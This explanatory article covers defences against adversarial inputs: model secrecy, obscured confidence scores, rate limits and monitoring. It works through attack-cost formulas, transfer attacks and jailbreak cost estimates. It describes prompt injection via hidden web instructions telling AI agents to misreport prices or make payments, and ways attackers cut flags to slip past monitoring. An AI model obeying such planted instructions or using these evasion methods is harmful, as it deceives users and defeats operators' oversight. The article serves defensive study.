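# Limiting model access, withholding confidence scores, rate limits and monitoring as defences against adversarial inputs

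## Adversarial inputs and what an attacker can see of a model

An adversarial input is one crafted to make a machine-learning model, such as an image classifier, a spam filter or the language model behind a chatbot, give a wrong or forbidden output. An attacker usually has to search for such an input, either by calculating from the model's inner workings or by trying many variants and observing the outputs. The model's operator can hinder this search by keeping secret the model's parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights, that determine how it behaves). The operator can also withhold or blur the confidence scores that accompany answers, limit who may use the model and how often, and monitor use for signs of such a search.

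### From a changed photograph to a planted instruction

Most of the research concerns images. Write $f$ for a classifier, $x$ for a photograph and $c(x)$ for its true label. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, express the attacker's aim as

$$f(x+\delta)\neq c(x), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, the change that the attacker makes to the photograph, and $\epsilon$ is a budget that keeps the change too small to arouse suspicion. The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure the size of the change. With $p=\infty$, the size is the largest change to any single colour value, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which people have trouble noticing. A targeted attack has the stricter aim $f(x+\delta)=\hat{y}$, where $\hat{y}$ is one particular wrong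 label. Perturbations can also be plainly visible, as long as they look innocent. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes an attack that defeated a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers on the signs.

An attacker changes text by swapping, adding or respelling words, so a numerical budget such as 8 steps out of 255 doesn't apply. The looser condition is that the message should still serve its purpose. Some of the earliest cases involved spam filters, and Vassilev and colleagues date them to 2004. A fairly small number of well-chosen extra words can make some statistical filters class a spam email as legitimate, according to *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025). *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025)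 reviews experiments in which synonyms and odd spacing inside the telltale words also worked.

An attacker can target an AI agent, a program that reads web pages and acts on a user's behalf, by planting instructions in the material it reads. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) tested this with a fake council page about bin collections. The page showed human visitors a subscription price of £52, but it also contained six hidden instructions for AI assistants, including one to report that the subscription was free. Four of the six reached the model as ordinary page text. Criminals also use this method. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found real sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

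Some authorities would classify the bin page and the stickered road sign separately. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats*, a guide from an open project on AI security, reserves "evasion" for misleading data and calls a planted instruction "prompt injection". The difference matters less than it might seem for the defences considered here, because in both cases an attacker has to find an input that works.

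### The search and the use

Finding an adversarial input and using it are separate acts, often far apart in time and place. The unit of the search is the query, which is one input sent to the model and the answer it returns. A search may take thousands of queries, or a great deal of computing and hardly any queries, so the measured effort of an attack depends on what one counts. Using the input may take only one query. For example, an attacker who plants an instruction in a web page can test wordings for a week on a private copy of the agent. The victim's agent then reads the page once, so its operator has only that page visit to examine.

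Spammers refine their messages by seeing which ones get through. Because they test these messages on the target itself, its operator can notice the search or slow it down.

Some attackers do not search systematically. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial inputs. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. Defences that hinder long searches do little against an attacker who needs only a few attempts and simple image edits, and most published measurements concern long searches.

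### Levels of access

How fast a search goes depends on what the attacker can see. Suya and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, how much information each answer contains, and the quality and quantity of the data the attacker already has. An operator can control the queries and answers but not the attacker's own data. The survey covers only black-box access, where the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but does not have the model's parameters. White-box access, which includes the parameters, gives the attacker more than any of the survey's categories.

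Suppose an online marketplace runs every uploaded photograph through a classifier with 1,000 categories and blocks the listing if the most likely category is a weapon. A seller wants to get a photograph of a pistol past the classifier.

If the seller has the parameters, the seller can compute the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change of the input changes the model's output fastest. For a photograph the gradient is a list with one entry per colour value, and a single calculation yields the whole list. The fast gradient sign method, which the OWASP AI Exchange gives as its white-box example, turns that list into a perturbation $p$ in one step:

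$$p = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, l)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $l$ is the correct label, and $J$ is a loss that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether to move each colour value up or down by $\epsilon$ to raise the loss. The marketplace receives nothing until the seller uploads the finished picture.

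Suppose instead that the marketplace keeps the parameters to itself but returns all 1,000 confidence scores, numbers for how likely the picture is to belong to each category: pistol 0.91, hair dryer 0.04, and so on down. The seller can no longer compute the gradient but can estimate it, by nudging one colour value, sending the picture again and noting how far the pistol score moved. If $F$ is the pistol score, $h$ a small step and $e_i$ a change to colour value $i$ alone, the estimate for that value is

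$$\frac{F(x+h e_i)-F(x-h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Estimating the gradient one value at a time is slow. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so at two queries per value, a single estimate takes 301,056 queries. The first attack of this type worked this way. Some later attacks test random patterns that change many values at once, while others don't estimate the gradient and keep whichever random changes help. Suya and colleagues report that such methods find many untargeted adversarial inputs in fewer than 100 queries.

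Commercial services tend to return only the top few scores. Google's Cloud Vision service has tens of thousands of labels, and users don't need a score for each. Clarifai's models return at most 200. Our seller might now see only three labels and their scores, with "pistol" at the top. That is enough for a seller who only wants to avoid the label "pistol", because its score still rises or falls with each attempt. A seller who needs the picture to be labelled "teapot" has a harder task, because the service doesn't return a score for "teapot" until it enters the top three.

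Little research covers attackers who can see only a model's single highest score. Suya and colleagues found one earlier attack designed for this setting, adapted a stronger attack to it, and tested both with a limit of 100,000 queries. Their adapted attack beat the earlier one but mostly did worse than an attack that used the label and ignored the score. Since an attacker can ignore the score, seeing it cannot be a handicap. Probably nobody has yet built good attacks for this setting, and an operator would be unwise to take the result as evidence of protection.

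With label-only access, the marketplace returns "pistol" or "hair dryer" without confidence scores, so most small changes to the photograph produce no visible effect. The seller can get round this by starting with a picture that already passes, perhaps a real photograph of a hair dryer, and altering it step by step towards the pistol while checking that the label holds. The search then runs along the decision boundary, the dividing line between inputs that get one label and inputs that get another. This method works, but it is slow. At a limit of 10,000 queries, Suya and colleagues put the best label-only attack at a success rate of 20 per cent, compared with near-perfect success for attacks with all the scores.

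The marketplace could reveal even less by reporting only whether it has accepted or blocked the listing. This gives the seller one bit per query, whereas a label out of 1,000 can carry almost ten. Suya and colleagues have no separate category for this; their nearest case is a face-recognition tool that returns "match" or "no match", which they count as label-only. A seller who only wants the picture to pass still gets the information they need, but one who wants it classified as a teapot learns almost nothing from "accepted".

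At the lowest level of access, the seller cannot query the model at all, perhaps because the marketplace closes an account after blocking one weapon listing. Suya and colleagues give the example of malware that has to get past a victim's detector that its author cannot query. The remaining option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker crafts the adversarial input on a substitute model they control and then uses it on the target. The substitute may be a free download, a model trained on the attacker's own data or a stolen copy of the target. Transfer attacks can succeed because models trained for the same task tend to have overlapping decision boundaries, but the success rate varies widely with how closely the two models resemble each other.

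### The four measures

According to its *AI Security Overview*, the OWASP AI Exchange has contributed 70 pages to a draft European standard for the EU's AI Act and another 70 to an international standard on AI security. Its catalogue divides the defences more finely than the four measures discussed here, but the four fit its categories fairly well.

The OWASP AI Exchange uses the term "runtime model confidentiality" for keeping the parameters secret by protecting the place where a running system stores them with ordinary security, such as access control and encryption. Its *Runtime conventional security threats* explains that an attacker with a copy of the model can experiment on it free of rate limits, access control and detection.

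"Obscure confidence" means removing confidence scores from the output, rounding them or replacing them with coarse ranges, so that they are less useful to an attacker optimising an adversarial input. The guide makes an exception where people need the scores, as in medical decision support, but even there it advises the operator to give no more detail than the task requires.

"Model access control" lets only identified and approved users query a model, and a "rate limit" caps the number of queries in a given time. The OWASP AI Exchange prefers a cap for each user, plus an overall cap to catch attackers who spread their queries over many accounts.

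Monitoring combines two controls. "Monitor use" means logging and correlating inputs, outputs and users, and "unwanted input series handling" means looking for suspicious patterns across many inputs. For example, a run of nearly identical pictures from one seller may indicate that the seller is searching for one that fools the model, even if each picture looks harmless. The operator can then slow the account, block it or investigate.

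If the marketplace keeps its model secret, the seller has to estimate the gradient instead of computing it, and obscuring the confidence scores removes the numbers needed for that estimate. Rate limits spread the remaining queries over days or weeks, which gives monitoring a chance to detect them. A seller can avoid most of these defences with a transfer attack, which is developed on a substitute model. For such attacks, the OWASP AI Exchange drops rate limits, obscured confidence and the analysis of input series from its list of controls, and adds protection against model theft.

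### Hiding errors and removing them

Other defences change the model so that it makes fewer such errors. In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial inputs during training and add them to the training data with the correct labels. Randomised smoothing classifies noisy copies of an input and takes the most likely answer, which makes it possible to prove, for some inputs, that no perturbation below a certain size will change the result. Formal verification aims to prove this by analysing the network's calculations, but it is difficult to apply to large networks. Vassilev and colleagues regard these three approaches as the ones that have remained effective. All three require extra computing time, and adversarial training and smoothing usually also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. The taxonomy still lists building a model that is both accurate and resistant as an open problem.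 Many other defences have failed. One group of researchers circumvented 13 published defences, and another bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs.

Secrecy, obscured confidence scores, rate limits and monitoring do not remove the model's errors. If the model mistakes some version of the pistol photograph for a hair dryer, that error exists before anyone looks for it. Once one seller finds that version, every seller with a copy can use it until the marketplace blocks the picture or changes the model. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that obscuring confidence can resemble gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients uninformative without removing the errors an attacker could use them to find, and which is known to be fragile when used alone.

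An operator can add the four measures to a model already in service, without retraining it or waiting for the open problem to be solved. But the measures also restrict legitimate users. A researcher who wants the scores, or a business that needs many queries, faces the same restrictions as the seller with the pistol. Vassilev and colleagues give this warning about limits on scores and queries for language models.

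## What it means to raise the cost of an attack

The four measures make a model's errors harder to find. How much harder depends on what the attacker spends or risks in searching for them. Researchers have mostly counted queries and treated them all alike, which suits an attacker who pays a fixed fee for each query but not a seller trying to list a pistol, who risks losing an account each time the marketplace's classifier recognises the weapon.

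### The price of a flag

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed a formula with two prices:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}} .$$

$Q_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of queries, and $c_0$ is the base cost of each, such as a fee, bandwidth or waiting time. $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number of queries that the model classifies as bad. Each flagged query adds a further cost $c_{\text{flagged}}$, because a flag may lead to throttling or a suspended account. Flagging depends only on the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong, so a photograph of a puppy that the classifier takes for a weapon is flagged, while a photograph of a pistol that it takes for something harmless is not.

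The researchers then counted the flagged queries in existing label-only attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using photographs from the ImageNet collection. Few of these photographs show anything objectionable, so they treated each photograph's original label as the bad one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to shrink the perturbation to a distance of 10 where $p=2$ (the square root of the summed squared changes), or 8/255 where $p=\infty$. The last column applies the formula with made-up prices of $0.001 a query and $0.10 a flag.

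| Attack | Measure of size | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost at the made-up prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | $p=2$ | 9,731 | 4,975 | $507 |
| Boundary Attack | $p=2$ | 4,555 | 3,843 | $389 |
| Sign-OPT | $p=2$ | 2,873 | 1,528 | $156 |
| HopSkipJump | $p=2$ | 1,752 | 953 | $97 |
| HopSkipJump | $p=\infty$ | 3,591 | 1,789 | $182 |
| RayS | $p=\infty$ | 328 | 244 | $25 |

For HopSkipJump with $p=2$, the queries cost $1.75 and the flags $95.30, so flags make up 98 per cent of the total. Doubling the price of a flag would add about $95 to the cost of the attack, compared with less than $2 for doubling the price of a query. Most legitimate users would be unaffected by a higher flag price, although any who are flagged, such as the puppy's owner, would also pay it.

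Real prices are hard to establish, so Debenedetti and colleagues made what they call an educated guess from the published rules of two social networks. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations but let users upload 1,000 photographs to an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers took to mean five to ten. They estimated that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. The ratio in the made-up prices, about 100, is much lower.

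### Attackers who adjust to the prices

An attacker who wants to avoid flags can search in a way that causes fewer of them. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to approach the decision boundary mainly from the permitted side, which replaces flagged queries with a larger number of unflagged ones. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the redesign of the RayS attack raised the number of queries needed from 225 to 311 but cut the number flagged from 172 to 79. At seven violations per account, the attacker needs 12 accounts instead of 25.

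The redesign helped HopSkipJump much less. It cut flagged queries by a factor of about 1.6 but increased unflagged ones by a factor of about 1,400. Applying those ratios to the table gives roughly 610 flagged queries and 1.1 million unflagged ones, which would cost about $1,200 at the made-up prices instead of $97. The redesign would save money only if a flag cost more than about 3,300 times as much as a query.

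Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, objected that the redesigned attacks treat unflagged queries as free. In their example, an attack on X (formerly Twitter) makes 100 flagged queries, which use up 10 accounts, and a million unflagged ones. The unflagged queries use up about 400 accounts if the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches the limit of 2,400 posts a day, instead of waiting for the next day. The figures from Debenedetti and colleagues imply a lower ratio, about 1,900 unflagged queries for each flagged one, but the unflagged queries would still need far more accounts than the flagged ones.

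Salmani and colleagues set the price of an unflagged query at 1 and write the total as

$$\text{cost} = N_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c^{*} + N_{\text{unflagged}} ,$$

where $c^{*}$ is the relative price of a flagged query. Earlier attacks in effect assume $c^{*}=1$, and the redesigned ones assume that it is infinite. Their own attacks take $c^{*}$ as a setting and choose more cautious queries as it rises. With $c^{*}$ at 2 or 5 this helped only a little. At 100 or 1,000 it often left a perturbation around 40 per cent smaller for the same total cost.

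Making each flag ten times as costly to the attacker will therefore raise the cost of an attack by less than ten times, because the attacker will trigger fewer flags. However, the attacker has to guess $c^{*}$, and the operator doesn't need to publish it.

### The cost of a success

The median figures above cover only successful attacks, but the many failed attempts also use queries. This matters particularly for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to comply with a request it should refuse. Researchers usually report the attack success rate within a fixed number of queries. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Under Pressure* that a model that complies at once and a model that complies on the tenth attempt both score 100 per cent.

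*TRACE* (2026) combines effort and success in one measure by dividing the average effort per attempt by the success rate. Suppose attackers spend 10 queries on each forbidden request and succeed with 80 per cent of them. Each success then takes 12.5 queries. Suppose a defence raises the effort to 20 queries and lowers the success rate to 40 per cent. Each success now takes 50 queries, four times as many, whereas the success rate alone would show only that attacks succeed half as often.

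*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives each successful attack a score between 0.8 and 1, depending on how much of the query budget it used. The range is so narrow that the score is a weak measure of how many queries an attack needs. A defence that forced every successful attacker to use the whole budget would lower the result by only a fifth.

Queries are also a poor unit when attacks differ in how much computing they need. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count arithmetic operations, following the older security idea of a "work factor", the computing effort needed to break a system. They tested small open models with at most ten steps per attack. On a model with 7 billion parameters, a gradient-based attack needed about 400 trillion operations to reach a 50 per cent success rate, while an attack that put the request into stock phrasings needed 23 trillion. The gradient-based attack needed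 20 times as many operations on this model as on a half-billion-parameter model from the same family, but the stock phrasings needed only 2.8 times as many. Because an attacker can choose the method, the relevant measure is the computing needed for the least demanding attack that works.

For current commercial models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated this cost in dollars. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompts that work on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Their imagined attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, discards it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on about 100. The estimate is roughly

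$$\text{price per attempt}\times\text{attempts per candidate}\times\text{candidates tried before a success},$$

with a correction for candidates that are near-copies of each other.

In July 2026, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in four of the five fields was between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated that finding one would cost at least $14,200, if any existed among the kind of candidates they tested. In biology, they found none for any of the four models.

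The ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. An attacker who skipped the quick test on 8 requests would pay $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5, and one without the researchers' tools might pay even more. The estimate includes only model usage fees, so $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is zero. A provider that suspends accounts would increase these figures. But the researchers left out attacks that adapt each attempt to the model's previous answers, and those may succeed where fixed prompts fail.

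### The argument for the measures

The case for making attacks more expensive has four premises:

1. The attacker has to search for an input that works.
2. The search needs feedback from the target.
3. The measure makes this feedback more expensive.
4. The attacker's budget is limited.

If all four are true, some attackers will run out of money, accounts or time before they succeed. All four have exceptions.

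Some attackers don't need to search for an attack because someone else has already found one. Timm and colleagues drew their 67 jailbreak techniques largely from research papers, code collections and online forums. They expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well, since providers block the ones that circulate widely, so they rewrote the prompts. A ready-made attack may therefore shorten the search without ending it. In other fields, attacks can succeed without any feedback from the model. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), the most practical attacks on systems that watch networks for intruders are simple changes to the traffic, which require no queries and no knowledge of the model. Making feedback harder to get does not hinder these attacks.

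Attackers can also get feedback from sources other than the target's official answers. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how the email security company Proofpoint attached its model's outputs to the headers of scanned emails. Researchers sent large numbers of emails, collected the outputs and trained a substitute model on them. Even when a system gives no answer, an attacker may still learn from what happens next. For example, an intruder whose malware stops reporting back can infer that the detector caught it.

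A transfer attack from a substitute model causes no flags until the attacker sends the finished input to the target, but it is less reliable. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, inputs crafted on one open model succeeded against another only 15 per cent of the time. Training the substitute on the target's own answers also requires queries, which may be flagged. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that innocent queries could be enough, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues expect the attacker to need examples from both sides of the boundary, including flagged ones. The second view seems more plausible for a weapons filter, because a model that has seen only permitted pictures has little information about where the filter draws the line. But the attacker needs to train the substitute only once and can then use it for many attacks.

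Even when a measure makes feedback more expensive, the increase may be too small to matter. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a small image classifier and needed about 7 queries on average with access to the model's parameters and about 63 without it. Despite the ninefold increase, 63 queries cost only six cents at the made-up price, or about $6 if the model flags every one. The attacker may also go elsewhere. Our seller has to get past this particular marketplace, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon can use any model capable of providing them. Timm and colleagues warn that such people could "shop around", in which case a provider that makes its own model harder to attack sends them to an easier one.

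Sharing the result of an attack lowers the cost for each person. If 50 sellers split the $97 for a working picture, each pays less than $2. One attacker can also spread the cost of a universal jailbreak by reusing it for many requests. The most expensive one for Grok 4.5, at $206, would have to work on at least 54 of the 72 test requests in its field, which comes to less than $4 a request. An operator can counter this by shortening the time for which a successful input keeps working.

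### How much access attackers really have

Most published attacks assume that it is easy to search for an adversarial input. Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers have let attack research assume too much access to the model and too many free queries, while expecting defences to be almost perfect. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defences against evasion at two leading security conferences in 2023.

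They criticise one of these attacks, on software that detects improper access to hospital records. It assumed that the attacker, a doctor or nurse, had the detector's parameters. Even the version that assumed only partial knowledge of the access log required the attacker to know nearly 25,000 entries, or 30 per cent of a week's total. A physician who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140.

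Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI how many queries outsiders could make to their systems. Of these, 36.5 per cent said that outsiders could make none, and about 15.5 per cent allowed fewer than 100. Only 4.8 per cent allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that 8 of the 11 published black-box attacks in their comparison needed. Another 15.6 per cent set no limit. At most 24 per cent of respondents reported allowing enough queries for the HopSkipJump attack, which uses 1,752, though 19 per cent didn't answer the question.

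Research therefore overestimates what attackers can do against many systems, but is about right for those without a limit, which include some of the most exposed. The survey dates from 2023 and covers companies of all kinds, so it may not represent public chatbots, which have to answer strangers.

Attackers' behaviour so far supports the same conclusion. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a phishing detector that attackers evaded by cropping and blurring images. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because attackers use simple methods while those work and may turn to better ones when a defence stops them.

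The main reason to test defences against attackers with every advantage is that the cost of an attack could fall. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work in which attackers who adapted to 12 recent defences got past them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original tests had reported success rates near zero. An operator needs one test that gives the attacker a realistic budget, to estimate today's cost, and another with a generous budget, to find out how far that cost could fall.

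### Delay, deterrence and prevention

A measure prevents an attack if the attacker cannot succeed with any budget they could have. It deters an attack if the attacker could succeed but expects to end up worse off by trying. If the attacker goes ahead and succeeds later than they otherwise would have, the measure has only delayed the attack.

Eykholt and colleagues compare query monitoring to a login page that locks users out after several wrong passwords. The same limit can prevent one attack and delay another. At ten guesses a day, trying every password of eight random lower-case letters would take 57 million years. At ten queries a day, the HopSkipJump attack would take about 175 days and the RayS attack about 33. Better attacks also shorten the delay. The original Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably, and later attacks need between a tenth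 and a thousandth as many.

Ehghaghi and colleagues think that defenders should aim for deterrence, by raising the cost "high enough to deter realistic threat actors", and should not expect perfect robustness. Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on its payoff as well as its cost. If a working input costs $C$ to find and brings in $v$ each time someone uses it, the attack pays when

$$n\cdot v > C ,$$

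where $n$ is the number of uses before the operator blocks the input or changes the model. Suppose that each pistol listing earns our seller $20. A picture that costs $97 to find has to work five times. If the marketplace usually removes such pictures after three uses, the seller loses money, even though the search succeeded. Raising $C$ and responding quickly therefore support each other. The calculation fails with attackers who aren't after profit, such as a terrorist group or a government, since no ordinary price may be high enough to put them off.

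Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use this reasoning in a structured argument that an AI assistant is safe to offer. Testers first estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then enters this estimate into a model of would-be attackers to forecast how many the effort will dissuade. While the assistant is in use, the developer keeps the forecast up to date in order to respond when the risk rises.

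Delay is enough when it gives the operator time to stop the attack. If the marketplace limits each account to 100 queries a day, HopSkipJump takes 18 days, and the seller causes about 380 flags in the first week. An operator who checks flagged accounts weekly can close the account before the search ends. Delay can also be enough when the model changes often, since the seller may have to start again after each update, or when the input loses its value after a certain date.

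Making an attack harder is not enough when nobody is monitoring the system, because a slow search that goes unnoticed can still succeed. It also helps little when the attacker searches on a substitute model, where the operator cannot see the activity, or when the target is a device that its maker cannot update quickly. The hardest case is an attack that needs to succeed only once to cause irreversible harm. If a chatbot gives someone usable instructions for a biological weapon, that person still has them after the operator blocks the prompt the next day.

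## Keeping the parameters secret

If the marketplace keeps its classifier's parameters secret, the seller has to search for an adversarial input using either the marketplace's service or another model. How much protection this gives depends largely on how well the other model can substitute for the hidden one.

### What the parameters give an attacker

The parameters let an attacker compute exact gradients. Take a toy weapon classifier that looks at only two features of a photograph, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how metallic the object looks ($x_1$) and how brightly coloured it is ($x_2$). It computes

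$$z = 4x_1 - 2x_2 - 1, \qquad F = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and blocks the listing if the weapon score $F$ is above 0.5. The seller's photograph has $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.3$, so $z=0.8$ and $F=0.69$, and the classifier blocks it. For the loss $J=-\ln F$, which rises as the weapon score falls, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = -(1-F)\,(4,\,-2) = (-1.24,\ 0.62).$$

The seller can see from the signs that the object should look less metallic and more colourful. A step of $\epsilon=0.2$ changes the photograph to $(0.4,\,0.5)$, which gives $z=-0.4$ and $F=0.40$, so the listing passes.

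With two features the seller hardly needs the gradient, because there are only four combinations of up and down to try. The gradient helps more as the number of values grows. Suppose a classifier of the same form takes all 150,528 colour values of a photograph as input, gives each a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, and scores the pistol at 0.91. Moving every value by 8/255 in the direction the gradient indicates lowers $z$ by 4.7 and the score to 0.08. Moving each value the same distance up or down at random typically changes $z$ by about 0.01, and the score stays at 0.91. Real networks are more complex, so attackers usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

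An attacker with a private copy of the model also needs only computing power to test inputs, and nobody else sees the tests. With a language model, the attacker may not even need an adversarial input, because further training can remove the model's tendency to refuse.

A defender can have some of these advantages without the others. Suya and colleagues describe a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a sealed area of the processor that keeps the parameters encrypted. The attacker cannot compute gradients there but can send unlimited queries, because the defender has no way to limit or monitor them.

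### Substitute models

Papernot, Jha and colleagues showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) that an attacker could do without the parameters by training a substitute. They had an online service, MetaMind, train a classifier on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. The service returned only labels. The researchers drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad, had the service label them and trained a substitute on the results. They then added variants of these images, chosen where the substitute's output was changing fastest, and had the service label those too. Each round doubled the collection, so six rounds brought it to 6,400 labelled images.

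The resulting substitute recognised only 67 per cent of digits, but MetaMind's classifier misread 78.72 per cent of the 10,000 adversarial images that the researchers crafted using the substitute. This rate rose to 84.24 per cent with a substitute that started from 150 digits in a standard test collection. Classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained for the researchers misread 96.19 and 88.94 per cent of adversarial images, respectively, when the substitutes were built with only 800 queries.

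The same 800 queries were used for all 10,000 images, so each success against Amazon took less than a tenth of a query on average. The HopSkipJump attack needs 1,752 queries for a single photograph. But this comparison overstates the substitute's advantage, because small grey digits are a much easier target than photographs. The perturbations were also almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255, and the Amazon and Google classifiers already misclassified about 8 per cent of ordinary digits.

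Keeping the type of model secret added little protection. Papernot and colleagues found that the substitute's design had a limited effect on the attack's success rate. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), found that adversarial inputs transferred between quite different learning methods, such as neural networks and decision trees.

The researchers also tested their substitute against models trained to resist adversarial inputs. One was trained only on perturbations of up to 0.15 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. When the attacker had this model's parameters and used perturbations of 0.3, the attack succeeded 10 per cent of the time. With a substitute instead, the rate rose to 39 per cent. The training had only masked the model's gradients, so the attacker could still use the substitute's gradients to find the model's errors. Training on perturbations of 0.3 cut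 both rates to about 1 per cent because it corrected the errors, at least for perturbations of that size.

### Success rates against commercial models

Chatbots that accept pictures use a vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers the language model can process. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) made adversarial images using three versions of CLIP, an openly available encoder trained to match pictures with captions. They then asked commercial models whether each picture contained the object it plainly showed, and counted "no" as a successful attack.

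In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) set a harder aim in tests on newer models in August 2026. Each altered picture had to make the model describe a second, unrelated picture. They made the altered pictures using five open models at once. Another AI model scored the similarity between the descriptions of the two pictures from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 counted as a success.

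| Target | Source | Aim | Budget | Images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Zhang and colleagues | Hide the object | 32/255 | 57 | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Zhang and colleagues | Hide the object | 32/255 | 57 | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jia and colleagues | Imitate another picture | 16/255 | 1,000 | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jia and colleagues | Imitate another picture | 16/255 | 1,000 | 75.6% |
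| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Jia and colleagues | Imitate another picture | 16/255 | 1,000 | 81.2% |

With 57 images, the first two rates could each be off by about 12 percentage points, but the gap between them is too wide to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's models use an encoder very similar to CLIP. If so, Anthropic's Claude was safer in 2025 because it resembled the public models less. That advantage seems to have been fragile, because when Jia and colleagues used a more varied set of substitutes, Claude Opus 5 did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Their attack also nearly doubled the success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol, from 32.3 per cent with the best earlier method, so secrecy can become less protective even if the model doesn't change.

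The success rates depend heavily on what counts as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) required a similarity of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Both papers tested an older attack, FOA, on GPT-5.4 and found almost the same average similarity, about 0.3, but its success rate was 29.6 per cent with the 0.5 threshold and 0.6 per cent with the 0.9 threshold. The stricter paper's own, stronger attack reached 3.8 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 12.1 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6.

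The appropriate threshold depends on the attacker's purpose. Our seller doesn't care what the marketplace's filter mistakes the pistol for, so even the looser rule is stricter than necessary. The stricter rule is closer to appropriate for an attacker who wants a model to read a particular false detail in a picture.

The seller also has to consider failed uploads. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular adversarial input will transfer. If each upload succeeded independently at a rate of 61.4 per cent, the seller would need fewer than two on average. At 0.6 per cent, the seller would need about 167, enough to use up 24 accounts at seven violations each. A transfer attack can avoid the marketplace's defences only if its success rate is fairly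 high.

Attackers can also combine transfer with queries. When Zhang and colleagues refined the transferred images with up to 1,000 queries to the target, their success rate on Claude Opus 4 rose from 31.6 to 64.9 per cent. Because the parameters are secret, the attacker still has to send queries for this refinement, and rate limits and monitoring can make that harder.

Text jailbreaks have transferred less well to newer models. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that the best attack it tested succeeded on 46.67 per cent of requests to GPT-4.1 but only 18.67 per cent to GPT-5, and most of the others failed on GPT-5 every time. Secrecy can't explain the difference, since OpenAI keeps the parameters of both models secret. Better safety training or additional filters probably account for most of it.

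### Why some attacks transfer

Whether a jailbreak transfers between two models depends partly on how similarly they represent their inputs. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open language models. For each model, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 others that the model represented most like each one. They counted two models as more similar the more these lists overlapped. The more similar the models, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Highly similar pairs never showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also shared jailbreaks.

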